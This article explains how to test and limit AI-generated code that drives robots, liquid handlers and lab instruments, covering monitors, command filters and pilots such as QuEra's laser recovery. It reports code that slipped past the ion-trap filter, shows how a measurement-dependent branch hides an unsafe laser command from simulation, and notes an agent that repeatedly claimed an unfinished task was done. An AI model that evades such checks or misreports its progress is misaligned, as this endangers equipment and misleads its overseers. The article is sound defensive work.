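The agent did much better when it had details of how each attempt failed. On two of the hardest tasks, its success rates were 100% and 98% when it had a log of each step and images of what went wrong, but 12% and 0%, even after eight rounds, when it was told only whether the attempt had succeeded. Anyone returning a failed simulation to a model should include a log of what happened as well as the result.

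The criterion for success also needs care. One task was to set a carton upright on a box. A program that knocked the carton flat scored 100% under the loose criterion "carton on box", but zero when the criterion required the carton to stand upright. Sun and colleagues had a person confirm each criterion and then hid the scoring code from the program so that it could not be exploited during practice.

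### How often simulated success failed on the real robot

*When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that program physical systems, reports that researchers rarely measure whether code that passes in simulation also works on the real machine. Sun and colleagues provide one of the best measurements. They ran the finished programs on four robots, three of which had practised in the simulated worlds without a demonstration of their own. In total, 223 of 280 real trials succeeded.

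| Robot | Success in simulation | Success on the real robot |
|---|---|---|
| xTrainer, which gave the demonstrations | 97% | 73 of 80 (91%) |
| Dual-arm Franka | 96% | 76 of 80 (95%) |
| ARX LIFT2 | 80% | 61 of 80 (76%) |
| Unitree G1, a humanoid | 84% on the same four tasks | 13 of 40 (33%) |

Similar averages don't prove that the simulator predicts individual failures, so for two of the robots, the researchers reproduced each real trial's layout in simulation and ran the same program again. The outcomes matched in 95% of trials on xTrainer and 90% on LIFT2.

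The first figure is limited evidence of the simulation's accuracy, because predicting success every time would have been right in 91% of xTrainer's trials. The LIFT2 result is more informative. LIFT2 had 19 real failures and only eight mismatches of any kind, so the simulation must have reproduced at least 11 of the failures.

Before a first run, the most important error to catch is a simulated success that fails in reality. The same numbers give an upper limit for this error. In the worst case, where every mismatch was of this kind, 4 of 77 simulated successes failed on xTrainer (5%) and 8 of 69 on LIFT2 (12%). The test conditions were favourable because the simulator received the objects' exact positions from the real trial.

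Code that works in simulation can fail on the real machine when the simulation omits something important. The humanoid's lower body was fixed in place in simulation, but on the real robot the balance controller shifts the whole body whenever the arms move. The program did not correct for this, and cup stacking fell from 100% success in simulation to three successes in ten real trials.

Li and colleagues collected a few other comparisons. Programs from a related system, ReSkill, succeeded in 72 of 80 simulated trials and 62 of 80 real ones. Another system's programs solved ten tasks in simulation, and eight of those also succeeded on the robot. *Agentic RSR* (2026) explains that this system's agent keeps adapting its behaviour during the real run, so the figure doesn't describe an unchanged program. The worst result came from robotic endoscopy, where a controller had looked sound in replays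 of recorded data but completed none of 16 physical insertions, with every attempt ending in an emergency stop.

These studies cover a few dozen tasks, nearly all with robot arms. *PLCWorld* provides no such comparison for factory programs, because nobody has checked its simulated plants against measurements from real equipment.

### What simulators leave out, and why to vary the conditions

Contact forces are hard to model, and many simulators omit them. In *PLCWorld*, if a part is in the right place when the gripper closes, the gripper holds it and can't crush it or let it slip. Code that passes in simulation could therefore still make a real gripper crack a rack that can't withstand more than 30 newtons.

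Liquids cause trouble in laboratories for the same reason. A simulated pipette moves to the right well and its plunger travels the right distance whether the real liquid is water or a syrup that clings to the tip. The code that drew air from an empty reservoir would also pass unless the simulator tracks how much liquid remains.

Wear changes a machine after someone has built the simulation. A valve that closed in half a second when new may take two seconds years later. If the simulation still uses the original figure, a program that no longer gives the valve enough time to close will keep passing.

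If a simulator's geometry is wrong, good code can fail in it and bad code can pass. Sun and colleagues tested for both problems by introducing errors into their simulated worlds. Programs that worked in the correct world failed in 12 of 18 cases when the objects were 10% to 20% too large, and in three of six cases when the table was two centimetres too low.

The more dangerous result came from stacking cups. The first draft of the program released the cup at the wrong height and succeeded in only 18% of runs in the correct world. That height happened to be right in the world with the low table, where the program succeeded in 98% of practice runs, which left the agent with almost no failures to correct. In three separate attempts, the programs it produced there succeeded in 18% to 20% of runs in the correct world.

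A recording of the real machine can expose such errors. The researchers replayed the robot's recorded movements from the successful demonstration in each simulated world. If the simulated gripper closed on air where the real one had picked up an apple, the simulated world was wrong. The replay and a comparison of the objects' outlines together flagged 13 of the 16 geometric errors that broke a program. The replay could not detect wrong values for mass or friction, because it looked almost the same when those values were wrong.

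When a quantity cannot be measured well, the program can instead be run in simulation with many different values for it. One task required the robot to pass a mug from one arm to the other and put it in a box. After practice with a single mass, the program succeeded in only 10% of runs with objects three times as heavy. After practice in four simulated worlds with different masses and frictions, it succeeded in every such run. On the drawer task, the program still failed every time with objects three times as heavy, even after the varied practice.

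The choice of what to vary depends on which errors are likely:

| Vary in the simulation | Error this can expose |
|---|---|
| Closing time of a gripper or valve | A fixed wait that is too short |
| Height of the table and size of the objects | A position that suits only one layout |
| Mass and friction | A grip that works only for light or rough objects |
| A sensor that never changes | A wait without a time limit |

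The ranges should come from the real equipment, including its slowest and oldest parts. Engineers can also alternate between simulation and physical testing. Li and colleagues describe SimEX, in which a coding agent uses a few real trials to correct the simulator, then uses the corrected simulator to diagnose failures and screen repairs. The system needed about ten minutes of work on the real robot to learn tasks such as folding a towel.

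## Dry runs and supervised first runs on the real equipment

A program that has passed in simulation still has to move the real machine for the first time. According to the technical manual of OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, studies in Sweden and Japan found that many robot accidents happen during assembly, installation and testing, not in normal operation. Design and setup errors first appear during these early stages, often while people are within the robot's reach.

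A staged first run adds the hazards one at a time:

| Stage | Robot arm | Machine tool | Liquid handler |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Log the commands with actuators disabled | A stand-in driver writes them to a file | Machine lock on, so the axes stay still | Simulator lists every step |
| 2. Run empty | Nothing in the gripper | Clamps in place, no workpiece | Empty plates and reservoirs |
| 3. Use a harmless substitute | Empty plastic tubes | Foam instead of metal | Dyed water |
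| 4. Use the real material, slowly | At most 250 mm per second | One command at a time | One column of wells, with pauses |
| 5. Run at full speed | Raise the speed in steps | Watch the first few parts | Run the whole plate |

The first movements in stages 2 and 3 should also be slow, with someone ready to stop the machine.

### Logging the commands and running empty

In stage 1, the program runs from start to finish and every command goes into a log. A stand-in driver for a robot arm should reject any function that the real driver lacks, or calls to invented functions will go unnoticed. In March 2026, Opentrons announced a tool that lets scientists step through AI-generated programs before a robot runs them. The tool tracks the pipette's position, liquid volumes and tip use. Agilent's *Simulating the protocol run* describes a virtual run for laboratories with several instruments. The virtual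 run can reveal a deadlock, or plates that spend different lengths of time at a critical step.

Many machine tools have a *machine lock* switch for this stage. Modern Machine Shop's *Key CNC Concept #10—Verifying CNC Programs Safely* explains that the control reads the whole program while the axes stay still. The control raises an alarm at a command it doesn't recognise, such as `G101` typed in place of `G01`. The spindle still turns and the turret still changes tools, so nobody should reach inside. GE Fanuc's *Power Mate H Motion Controller Operator's Manual* (1996) warns that machine lock may shift the workpiece's coordinate system. The operator therefore has to confirm the origin before the axes move.

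The log shows what the program commands but not how the machine will respond, and its timing may be unrealistic. ManualsLib's *Operation Switch Functions and Other Functions*, a page from a machine control's manual, describes a setting that processes movements at 60 metres per minute and ignores programmed waits. Stage 2 can begin once the program has finished without an alarm and someone has compared the log with the request.

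For laboratory robots, Agilent's *Performing dry runs* recommends a run with empty labware for every new program. This run is also the final check on *teachpoints*, the positions recorded for the arm. On a machine tool, the operator turns the speed dials to their lowest setting and starts the program with a finger on *feed hold*, the button that stops the axes. The low setting is important because, according to GE Fanuc's manual, the dry-run speed can be higher than the programmed speed. Modern Machine Shop suggests repeating the run, since an operator watching for a crash may miss a spindle turning the wrong way.

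One serious error stays hidden while the operator controls the speed:

```
G0 X40 Y10 Z2       ; move quickly to 2 mm above the part
Z-15 F100           ; drill the hole, but G1 is missing
```

`G0` selects the machine's fastest movement and stays in force until another command replaces it. The second line needs `G1`, which would make the drill advance at 100 mm per minute. Without it, the drill plunges into the metal at full speed and breaks, which may injure the operator. In a dry run, the drill moves at the speed set on the dial for both lines, so the two moves look the same. Modern Machine Shop therefore recommends another empty run with the dry-run switch off.

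A run with no load or part in place can't show whether a gripper will hold the load or whether a tool will stop at the right distance from the part. Programmers often end the fast approach only 2.5 mm from the part's surface. The operator can continue once every position is correct and, on a machine tool, only the intended movements are fast.

### Substitutes, then the real material at low speed

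In stage 3, the machine holds, cuts or pours something harmless. This can expose a weak grip, a reservoir that runs dry, or a load that hits an obstacle the empty gripper had cleared.

When the test liquid is water, weighing the plate before and after the run checks the amounts. If a program should put 50 microlitres into each of 96 wells, the plate should gain 4.8 grams. A gain of about five milligrams would point to a thousandfold error like GPT-5's at Ginkgo. The weight doesn't show which wells received the liquid, so someone should also check the pattern of the dye. This stage doesn't test how the real materials behave, because foam resists the tool less than aluminium does and water may not behave like the reagent. Stage 4 can begin when the amounts and positions match the request.

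The first run with the real material should be slow, or stop after every command. OSHA limits any part of a robot application to 250 mm (10 inches) per second while someone is teaching the robot its positions. The 2025 edition of the robot safety standard ISO 10218 has the same limit, according to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*. The EU recognised that edition as a harmonised standard on 7 September 2026.

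A person working within the robot's reach also holds an *enabling device*, a three-position switch. The robot moves only while the switch is held in the middle position, so it stops if the person lets go or squeezes hard in alarm. Hyundai Robotics' *Safety Measures When Operating the Robot* also calls for a second worker outside the guard, ready to press the emergency stop.

The speed limit gives people time to react. If pressing the stop takes half a second, an arm moving at 250 mm per second travels 125 mm before it begins to brake. At one metre per second, the speed of the robot dog that the organiser had to grab, the distance is half a metre.

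On a machine tool, *single block* mode stops the program after each command. The operator also turns on the dry-run switch while a tool approaches the part, checks the gap between them, and turns the switch off before the tool cuts. If the tool offset is set to leave extra metal, the operator can measure the first cut and correct it.

According to GE Fanuc, a program can turn off feed hold, the speed override and single block through the system variable `#3004`. A reviewer should search generated code for this variable before anyone relies on those controls.

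A liquid handler's first run can use one column of expendable samples and pause after each transfer. This slow run shows whether the program works with the real material, but it does not reveal faults that depend on speed. The operator can start raising the speed once every command has ended in the right place.

### Raising the speed

A robot arm that clears a fixture in a slow test can crash into it at a higher speed, because the arm's path becomes more rounded as it moves faster, according to Yaskawa Motoman's *Playback Trajectory Check Function High Accuracy Test Run*. The company's controller has a test mode that follows the full-speed path at no more than 25% of the maximum speed, but it can't reproduce some functions, including sensor functions and synchronisation with a conveyor.

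ABB robots, by contrast, follow the same path at any speed, according to a reply on ABB's user forum. The supervisor needs to know which kind of controller the arm has. If it rounds the path at higher speeds, the supervisor should raise the speed gradually and check the clearances at each step.

Running the equipment at full speed can reveal vibration, spills and missed grips, but a few good runs won't expose a fault that appears only when a part wears or a sensor fails. Modern Machine Shop recommends limiting fast movements for the first few workpieces and verifying the program again after any major change. People will be tempted to skip that repeat verification when an AI agent keeps revising the program. Comparing the new log with the old one shows which commands changed and therefore which movements need a new supervised run.

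### When the dry run follows another branch

Some programs contain a switch for dry runs. Opentrons' *Use Case*, a documentation page on such switches, shows how to use one to skip heating and long waits, mix once instead of ten times, and return clean tips to their rack. This saves time, but the skipped commands remain untested. A generated program might contain this:

```
if protocol.params.dry_run is False:
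    hs_mod.set_and_wait_for_temperature(celsius=80)
    protocol.delay(minutes=10)
hs_mod.open_labware_latch()
protocol.move_labware(plate, "D2", use_gripper=True)
protocol.pause("Seal the plate by hand")
```

In the dry run, the gripper brings a cold plate to slot D2 and the technician seals it, but in the live run the program prompts the technician to handle a plate that has just been at 80 °C. Opentrons' simulator accepts both versions.

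To find what the dry run left out, someone can run stage 1 with the switch in each position and compare the logs:

```
DRY RUN                  LIVE RUN
                         heat to 80 °C
                         wait 10 minutes
open latch               open latch
move plate to D2         move plate to D2
pause                    pause
```

The live log has no command to cool the plate or turn off the heater. In the company's own example, the dry-run parameter also replaces the gripper's movement of tip racks with a software reset, so the dry run never tests that movement. The parameter is `False` by default, so a technician who forgets to change it starts a live run. An empty run of the unchanged program takes longer but tests the same code that the live run will use.

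### Stand-in sensors, water and slow motion

A stand-in sensor that always returns the same value can also keep part of a program from running. According to Opentrons' *Absorbance Plate Reader*, the simulated reader returns zero for every well. If a program dilutes every sample that reads above 1.5, the simulation log will contain no dilutions.

Dividing by one of those zeros stops the simulation with an error. The documentation suggests using `is_simulating()` to supply dummy data or skip the division. If a model writes code that skips the division, the simulation no longer tests that calculation. It is better to supply several sets of dummy readings, including values just above and below each threshold. A run with an empty plate on the real reader can also leave code untested, because the readings may all fall below the threshold.

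A test run with water can hide errors in a pipetting program. Glycerol is thick and leaves the tip slowly, so some of it may still be inside when the pipette moves on. Ethanol can drip before the tip reaches the well. Before the first full run, the laboratory can dispense the actual reagent a few times, weigh it, and divide the mass by the reagent's density to get the volume.

Slow motion can hide a fault in the timing between two devices:

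```
gripper.close(force=5)                          # returns at once
arm.move_to(x=0.40, y=0.10, z=0.25, speed=0.5)
```

Suppose the gripper takes 0.4 seconds to close and the arm starts at a height of 12 cm. In a test at 2 cm per second, the arm rises only 8 mm before the fingers close, so they still catch the vial. At the programmed speed, the arm rises the full 13 cm in about 0.3 seconds, so the fingers close too late and miss the vial.

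### RABIT: from a simulator to cardboard instruments to the laboratory

*RABIT, a Robot Arm Bug Intervention Tool for Self-Driving Labs* (Wattoo, Vitis and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to test dangerous programs without risking expensive equipment. The researchers built it with the Hein Lab, a chemistry laboratory at the University of British Columbia where a robot arm serves a powder doser, a syringe pump, a centrifuge, a shaker and a hotplate. They wanted to catch mistakes by inexperienced people who write Python scripts for these devices. In one case, a programmer forgot the command to open the doser's glass door, and the door broke.

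RABIT checks each command against rules about how the devices interact. An arm's own safety limits may stop it from hitting the ground, for example, but they take no account of a closed door on another device. The team took the rules from three months of recorded commands, the laboratory's existing scripts, and conversations with its staff. Eleven rules are general, and four are specific to the Hein Lab:

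| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| General | An arm can't enter a device whose door is closed |
| General | A device can't heat or stir an empty container |
| Hein Lab | Liquid can go into a container only if it already holds a solid |
| Hein Lab | A container needs a stopper before it enters the centrifuge |

RABIT stops the program before a command that would break a rule. After each permitted command, it compares the devices' reported state with the expected state and raises an alarm if the two differ. Stopping the program can leave a robot arm holding a volatile substance.

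Wattoo and colleagues tested programs at three levels: a simulator, a testbed, and the laboratory itself. The simulator shows one arm among boxes that represent the devices. The testbed has two inexpensive arms with cardboard and toy instruments, so a collision costs little.

| Level | Faults RABIT caught | Faults it missed or caught late |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator | An arm moving into the vial rack, a collision after a skipped movement | It can't model two arms, or a held vial hitting a device |
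| Testbed | Every wrong use of a door | Two arms colliding, a held vial hitting the platform, an arm carrying on without a vial |
| Real laboratory | A pick-up position that was too low, more powder than the vial could hold | None of the faults that one user tried |

In the main test, a collaborator acting as a naive programmer made 16 potentially unsafe changes to working scripts. RABIT caught eight at first. After the researchers revised it, it caught 12, and the simulator exposed one more. The 12 included all six faults that could have broken expensive equipment, but only one of the three that would merely have wasted material. RABIT raised no false alarms.

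The low-cost testbed exposed gaps in the rules. One change lowered a position from 0.10 to 0.08. RABIT stopped the arm when its gripper was empty, but when the gripper held a vial, the vial hit the platform before RABIT raised an alarm. The researchers then included the held object in the arm's dimensions.

The two arms collided because RABIT had no accurate coordinate frame that covered both. Converting their positions to a common frame gave an average error of 3 cm. The researchers instead kept one arm still while the other moved, or put a virtual wall between them.

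Two other faults were silent. When the program left out the command to pick up a vial, the experiment continued without one, and the gripper had no sensor to detect this. One model of arm ignored commands to move to positions it couldn't reach. It then went straight to the next position, which could take it into an obstacle that the skipped movement was meant to avoid. The simulator caught that collision because it checks the whole path as well as the destination.

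### What RABIT's results mean for generated code

The rules apply to commands, so they work the same way whether a student or a language model wrote the program. RABIT's first general rule, for example, forbids putting a plate into a closed device, which most of the programs in the PRISM experiment tried to do.

The detection rate is harder to apply to code written by a language model. The 16 faults came from small changes to working scripts and involved doors, colliding arms, missing vials and altered positions. A generated program may also contain an invented function, a wrong unit or a misreading of the whole request. Wattoo and colleagues warn that their figures may not predict how often RABIT would catch faults in practice, even for human errors.

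The description of the laboratory can contain mistakes too. One Hein Lab researcher spent three hours entering the equipment details, and correcting them took about four more. One error was a position with a minus sign instead of a plus. As with tests and properties, the same model shouldn't write both this description and the program, so someone should measure the positions separately.

### AEGIS: watching the pipette with a camera

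A correct command can still fail at the pipette, for example when a tip is missing or some liquid stays in the tip. The Opentrons OT-2 has no sensor to detect these failures, so *AEGIS* monitors the pipette with a webcam in addition to checking the program against rules before the run.

For each well, the monitor takes four images of the tip: as it draws up liquid, on the way to the well, as it dispenses, and afterwards. The researchers trained it on 26 normal wells and no failures. A statistical method called *principal component analysis* found 15 patterns that account for 97.7% of the variation among the normal images. The monitor rebuilds each new set of images from those patterns alone and measures what is left over:

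```
score = sum of (pixel in the new images - pixel in the rebuilt images)²
```

A normal well should score low. A tip that still holds liquid after dispensing should score higher, because the 15 patterns can't reproduce it accurately.

In a test on recorded images, the score detected 23 of 36 planted failures and wrongly flagged 6 of 10 normal wells. It detected all three cases in which only a quarter of the liquid had come out, but only one of the three in which three quarters had come out. It also detected only one of six air bubbles. With a smaller pipette, it detected only 31% of failures.

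At that false-alarm rate, a 96-well plate with two real failures would produce about 56 false alarms, which would be a serious problem if the score alone could stop the robot. In live runs, *AEGIS* therefore sends unusual wells to Claude Opus 4.7, which examines the images and decides whether to pause the robot. About 16% of wells go to the model, at an estimated cost of $1.63 per plate, compared with $10.33 for sending every well.

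The researchers planted each failure in five live runs:

| Planted failure | Unusual wells go to the model | Every well goes to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Missing tip | 5 of 5 | Not tested separately |
| Partial dispense, red dye | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Partial dispense, yellow dye | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Partial dispense, water | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| No liquid drawn up, red dye | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

A missing tip is the easiest failure to catch because the software that locates the tip finds nothing. The other rates are uncertain because there were only five runs per failure. The 95% confidence interval for three catches in five runs is 23% to 88%.

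Water is almost invisible in a clear tip seen from the side. The score detected eight of 12 water failures in the recorded images, the same as for red dye, but the live system missed them. The researchers attribute this to the range of scores the system treated as normal and to the model's judgement of the images. A camera test with dyed water in stage 3 could therefore give false confidence in the monitor if the real reagent is clear.

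The monitor can also miss an error that affects every well, because it sets its normal range from the first six wells of each live run. If a generated program dispenses too little into all of them, the monitor will treat underfilling as normal for the rest of the plate. It would also miss liquid dispensed cleanly into the wrong well.

### What a liquid handler can do in 13 seconds

After a failed dispense, *AEGIS* waits four seconds for the images, and the model takes another 5.5 seconds to examine them. The robot finishes its current step before pausing. In nine measured runs, it stopped an average of 13.27 seconds after the failure.

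In those runs, the robot dropped its tip after every well, and the pause took effect at that point, so no other well was affected. A program that keeps the same tip can get much further before it pauses. At one well every five seconds, it would fill two more wells in 13 seconds and start on a third. An eight-channel pipette working at that pace would fill 16, although the researchers haven't tested the monitor with one.

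Pausing sooner would help only a little. Even if the robot stopped as soon as the command arrived at 9.5 seconds, the single pipette would already have filled one more well and nearly finished the next. Changing tips after each well gives the robot a place to stop before it contaminates another sample.

This kind of monitor is too slow to prevent collisions. An arm moving at the reduced speed of 250 mm per second would travel 3.3 metres during the 13.27-second delay.

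## Software limits that check each command before it reaches the machine

A software limit stops a bad command before it reaches the device, whereas a camera like the one in AEGIS responds after something has gone wrong. The generated program sends each command to a separate program, the filter, which holds the only connection to the device. The filter compares the command with bounds that people have set, and blocks it if it exceeds a bound or if no bound covers it.

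For the chemist's arm, the core of a filter could be this short:

```
LIMITS = {("arm", "speed"):     (0, 0.10),       # metres per second
          ("gripper", "force"): (15, 25)}        # newtons

def send(device, setting, value):
    if (device, setting) not in LIMITS:
        raise Blocked(f"No limits for {device} {setting}")
    low, high = LIMITS[(device, setting)]
    if not (low <= value <= high):
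        raise Blocked(f"{setting} is {value}; permitted: {low} to {high}")
    driver.write(device, setting, value)
```

This filter would have stopped the 40-newton grip command in the first program for moving the rack, which was enough force to crack the rack. The filter checks that the value lies inside the range because a failed calculation can produce Python's "not a number" value, which is neither below the minimum nor above the maximum. A filter that tested only for those two conditions would let that value through.

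The filter also blocks an excessive value instead of reducing it to the maximum. If it turned a request for 500 microlitres into 50, the program would continue with an amount nobody chose.

### Keeping generated code away from the device

The filter can be bypassed if it runs in the same Python process as the generated code, because that code could import the device driver and call it directly. A model might do this just by copying an example that uses the driver. The filter therefore needs to run under its own user account or on its own computer, and the generated program must have no other route to the device.

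Du, Yin and colleagues (2026) recommend this separation in *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities*, drawing on AI agents at the Advanced Photon Source, an X-ray facility at Argonne National Laboratory. They treat an agent as a "fallible operator" that may misread a limit in its prompt, so they would put limits on travel, speed and exposure in the device's firmware or the facility's control system wherever possible, and otherwise in conventional code between the agent and the equipment.

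One option is a gateway between the agent's computer and the control system. By default, the agent can read a named set of values but can't change them. Staff then allow writes only to the channels a particular job has to change. The restriction holds even if a generated script opens its own connection, because that connection also passes through the gateway.

Du and colleagues also advise giving agents high-level functions, an approach similar to the schema at Ginkgo. An agent that needs an image should call one function with a location and a step size. Tested code then moves the motors, opens the shutter and reads the detector in the right order.

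### From a script to an ion trap in seven steps

*A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code* (Wang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that researchers at Duke University and the University of Maryland built for an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8. The agent wrote its own control code from scratch instead of choosing from ready-made functions. The researchers' apparatus uses electric fields to hold ions (electrically charged atoms or molecules) in a vacuum while lasers cool and measure them. ARTIQ, the laboratory's control software, runs the agent's Python programs and times their operations to the nanosecond.

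Each script goes through these steps:

1. The agent submits the script to the filter, which is its only connection to the laboratory.
2. The filter screens the code without running it. It rejects constructs on a list of forbidden ones, such as commands to the host computer's operating system.
3. A separate computer runs the script in a simulation, with software models in place of the real devices.
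4. The simulation produces a trace of every hardware operation, including laser frequencies and amplitudes, output voltages and digital pulses.
5. The filter compares each operation with the bounds for that particular device. A single violation blocks the whole script.
6. If every operation passes, the filter issues a token, a digital permit that works once and only for that exact request.
7. The filter forwards the script to ARTIQ, and the results and logs go back to the agent.

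If an agent changes one voltage in an approved script to fix a bug, the old token doesn't apply to the new script, so the filter simulates and checks it again. If the agent resubmits an identical script, the filter skips the simulation and issues a new token.

An operator has to approve sensitive actions, such as turning off the trap's radio-frequency field, which releases all the ions so that someone has to reload the trap. Using instruments that the simulation doesn't cover also requires a token from a person, who can make it valid for several uses and revoke it later. If the filter can't reach the simulation computer, it blocks the script and sends it to the operator.

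The researchers gave the agent no control over two devices. The filter rejects any script that operates the valve admitting oxygen to the vacuum chamber. The oven that supplies atoms to the trap has its own power supply, and the agent has no interface to it.

No language model takes part in the automatic decision, which depends only on the script, the simulation and the limits. This makes the filter predictable. In the test, it passed all 631 legitimate calibration scripts. If future scripts resemble these, the true rate of wrong rejections is probably below 0.5%. The test used Maryland's live control hardware, without signals from trapped ions.

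In adversarial tests, the filter stopped every direct request that exceeded a configured limit, but some deliberately evasive code got past it. It therefore protects better against mistakes than against attacks. The screening in step 2 also allows anything not on its list. Wang and colleagues plan to replace that list with a list of permitted constructs, which would block unfamiliar code by default but might reject some legitimate scripts.

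### What the agent built, and where it needed advice

At Duke, the agent built five calibrations for a pair of ions. The operator began each with a short request and supplied facts such as the laser alignment and magnetic field strength.

| Calibration | Purpose | Operator's advice |
|---|---|---|
| Doppler cooling | Slow the ions with a laser | None |
| Spectroscopy | Find the exact frequency that the ion absorbs | None |
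| Sideband cooling | Remove most of the remaining vibration | Take more measurements, fit whole scans instead of single points, and shorten the sequence |
| Rabi flopping | Find how long a pulse must last to switch the ion's state | None |
| Ramsey measurement | Measure how long the quantum state survives | None |

The agent's first version of sideband cooling took about 80 milliseconds. After the operator asked for something faster, it switched to a different method that took 19 milliseconds and cooled the ions about as well.

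The agent needed much more help with a harder task. Power lines create a magnetic field that oscillates 60 times a second and disturbs the ions. The agent had to measure this field with the ions, then drive a coil through a waveform generator to cancel it. With the final waveform, the quantum signal lasted about 1,480 microseconds, up from about 180 without compensation.

On the way there, the agent kept adjusting the overall strength and timing of the waveform long after this had stopped helping, because each of the field's several frequencies needed its own correction. It repeatedly declared the job finished, and the operator had to redirect it. When the researchers later put the same technical questions to the model in a fresh conversation, it answered them correctly. They conclude that it had the knowledge but did not recognise when to change its approach. This account rests on one campaign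 with one model, but numerical limits cannot detect this kind of failure, because a poor waveform can still be safe.

### Mistakes that the filter can miss

Like Opentrons' simulated plate reader, the simulated light detector always returns zero. In this simplified script, the laser's limit is 60 milliwatts:

```
counts = detector.count()          # always 0 in the simulation
if counts > 20:
    laser.set(power=90)            # runs only on the real machine
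```

The trace contains no command to set 90 milliwatts, so the script passes step 5. The screening rejects branches like this when it detects them, but it can't detect every form. Simulating both branches would help here, but a script with 20 yes-or-no measurements can have more than a million paths, and a loop that runs until a reading changes has no fixed number of paths.

The filter checks commands before the script runs, so it can fully check only scripts whose commands don't depend on measurements. The calibrations at Duke met this condition because each script fixed all its hardware operations before reading any result. A filter that checks each command as the program issues it would cover whichever branch runs. A liquid handler can usually wait a few milliseconds for each check, but ion pulses timed to the nanosecond can't, so the device's own electronics would have to enforce the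 limit.

Devices missing from the operator's list are another gap, and the paper is inconsistent about them. In its description of the filter, the filter blocks commands to a device without limits and refers them to the operator, but in its list of known boundaries, commands to undeclared channels pass. Anyone installing such a filter should test this by sending a harmless command to an unlisted channel.

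The limits can be wrong. If an operator types 600 instead of 60, the filter will allow every value up to 600. The filter stores its approvals, so after correcting the limit, the operator must delete the approvals for scripts that passed under the old one. Otherwise, an identical script can run again without a new check. The simulation also has errors, because it doesn't reproduce every advanced feature of the device drivers.

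### Two safe beams that add up to an unsafe one

Limits on single devices can also miss a danger that comes from using them together. The numbers in this example are illustrative. Two laser beams pass through the same glass part, which can bear 100 milliwatts. The operator limits each beam to 60 milliwatts, and a script issues three commands:

| Command | Beam A | Beam B | Each at most 60? | Total at most 100? |
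|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set A to 55 | 55 | 0 | Yes | Yes, 55 |
| Set B to 55 | 55 | 55 | Yes | No, 110 |
| Set A to 40 | 40 | 55 | Yes | Yes, 95 |

The two beams share a part, which is overloaded between the second and third commands even though each command and the final state are within their limits. The filter needs a rule for the total load on that part and has to apply it after every command. Wang and colleagues leave such combined limits to the operator, who has to know that the beams share the part.

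Even a limit on the beams' total power can fail if the commands come from different scripts. Suppose one script ends with beam A still at 55 milliwatts, and the next sets beam B to 55. The filter counts only the power set by the script it is checking, so it calculates a total of 55 for the second script when the actual total is 110. The operator could require every script to start by switching both beams off, or have the filter read the actual power of each beam first. Lowering both beams' limits to 50 is simpler and always safe for the glass, but then neither beam can use more than 50 milliwatts even when the other is off.

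The same problem arises if a person and an agent use the instrument at the same time. Du and colleagues recommend a lock that lets only one of them change settings at a time. The lock should sit where every command to the instrument must pass, because a lock inside the agent's software can't stop a person's script.

A script can also stay within every limit but make no sense as an experiment. For example, it might record data all night with the laser's shutter closed. The trapped-ion filter doesn't check for such mistakes. The researchers expect the agent to notice them from the results, which works only if the results look wrong.

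### Anthropic's Model Hardware Standard

The trapped-ion filter depends on a simulator for one kind of control system, and few laboratories have an equivalent for all their instruments. On 27 August 2026, Anthropic opened a research preview of a more general approach, the Model Hardware Standard (MHS). It began as a collaboration with the Janelia Research Campus, a biomedical research centre. MHS gives each device a driver with the same basic commands. A "read" command gets a value, such as the current temperature, and a "write" command changes one, such as the target temperature.

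The driver also produces a reference file that tells an agent what the device can measure, what the agent can adjust and which safety limits the system will enforce. Users add facts that the code doesn't contain, such as the weight of a robot arm, in ordinary language. They can write these themselves or let an agent interview them. For a hot plate, the file might contain something like this, in a format invented for illustration:

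```
READ    plate temperature, °C
WRITE   target temperature, 4 to 80 °C   (enforced)
NOTE    No active cooling. The surface stays hot after switch-off.
```

Software can enforce the range on the second line whatever the model does. The note only informs the model, which may still ask someone to pick up a hot plate. A person should check the limits against the manual, especially if an agent drafted them, because the software will enforce whatever numbers are in this file, even wrong ones.

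Agents can send commands one at a time or combine them in a program. MHS works with models from any company, but not with equipment that lacks a programming interface. *Anthropic makes first move into physical AI* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic is helping manufacturers add one.

### QuEra's laser and Genentech's foam

The most detailed pilot comes from QuEra, a company that builds quantum computers from neutral atoms. Its lasers have to stay at exact frequencies, but a disturbance can leave a laser stable at the wrong frequency, so it appears to have recovered when it hasn't. According to QuEra's *Holding the Light* (2026), Claude used MHS to experiment on a test system worth about $700,000 and wrote a program that diagnoses the disturbance and restores the laser.

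The finished program is conventional code that runs without a language model. QuEra tested it on seven kinds of disturbance, 100 times each, and it succeeded in 695 of 700 trials. The easier recoveries took between 0.9 and 5.4 seconds and the hardest took about 10 to 14 seconds, while a human expert needs five to ten minutes. The laser also lost its frequency 43 times on its own during the pilot, and the program restored it every time.

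In all five failures, the program correctly reported no success. It reports success only if the laser is stable and a separate measurement confirms its wavelength. The generated program includes this check but not the safety limits, which QuEra says MHS enforces at the hardware interface, independently of the model.

In a second task, the agent tried roughly 12,500 combinations of settings to reduce the laser's noise. The system detected and reversed every setting that made the laser lose its lock. Residual noise fell to a fifth of its earlier level. This kind of search suits an agent because a bad setting wastes a few seconds and the system can undo it, unlike physical damage such as a cracked rack.

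A laser specialist still had to catch the agent more than once before it spent effort on something that looked right but wasn't. Gonzales (2026) notes in *Anthropic’s Claude Helped Automate Quantum Computer Laser Controls* that QuEra's engineers set the boundaries and defined success, and that the company had not yet used the program on its live quantum processors. QuEra doesn't report how many commands the limits blocked, so the pilot is better evidence for the recovery program than for the limits.

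At the biotechnology company Genentech, Claude used MHS to run a standard test that measures the protein in a sample, using a liquid handler, a robot arm and a plate reader. Some samples foamed and caused errors, which Claude treated as software bugs. Genentech's researchers had to guide it to recognise that the problem was physical and needed a physical fix.

Foam contains air, so a pipette that draws it up can deliver too little liquid even though the plunger moves the right distance. An agent that mistakes this for a bug may repeatedly rewrite a correct program, and each version can pass every software limit yet use up more of the sample when it runs. Stopping the agent after two failed repairs and having someone inspect the plate would reduce the waste.

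### What the company and its critics say about MHS

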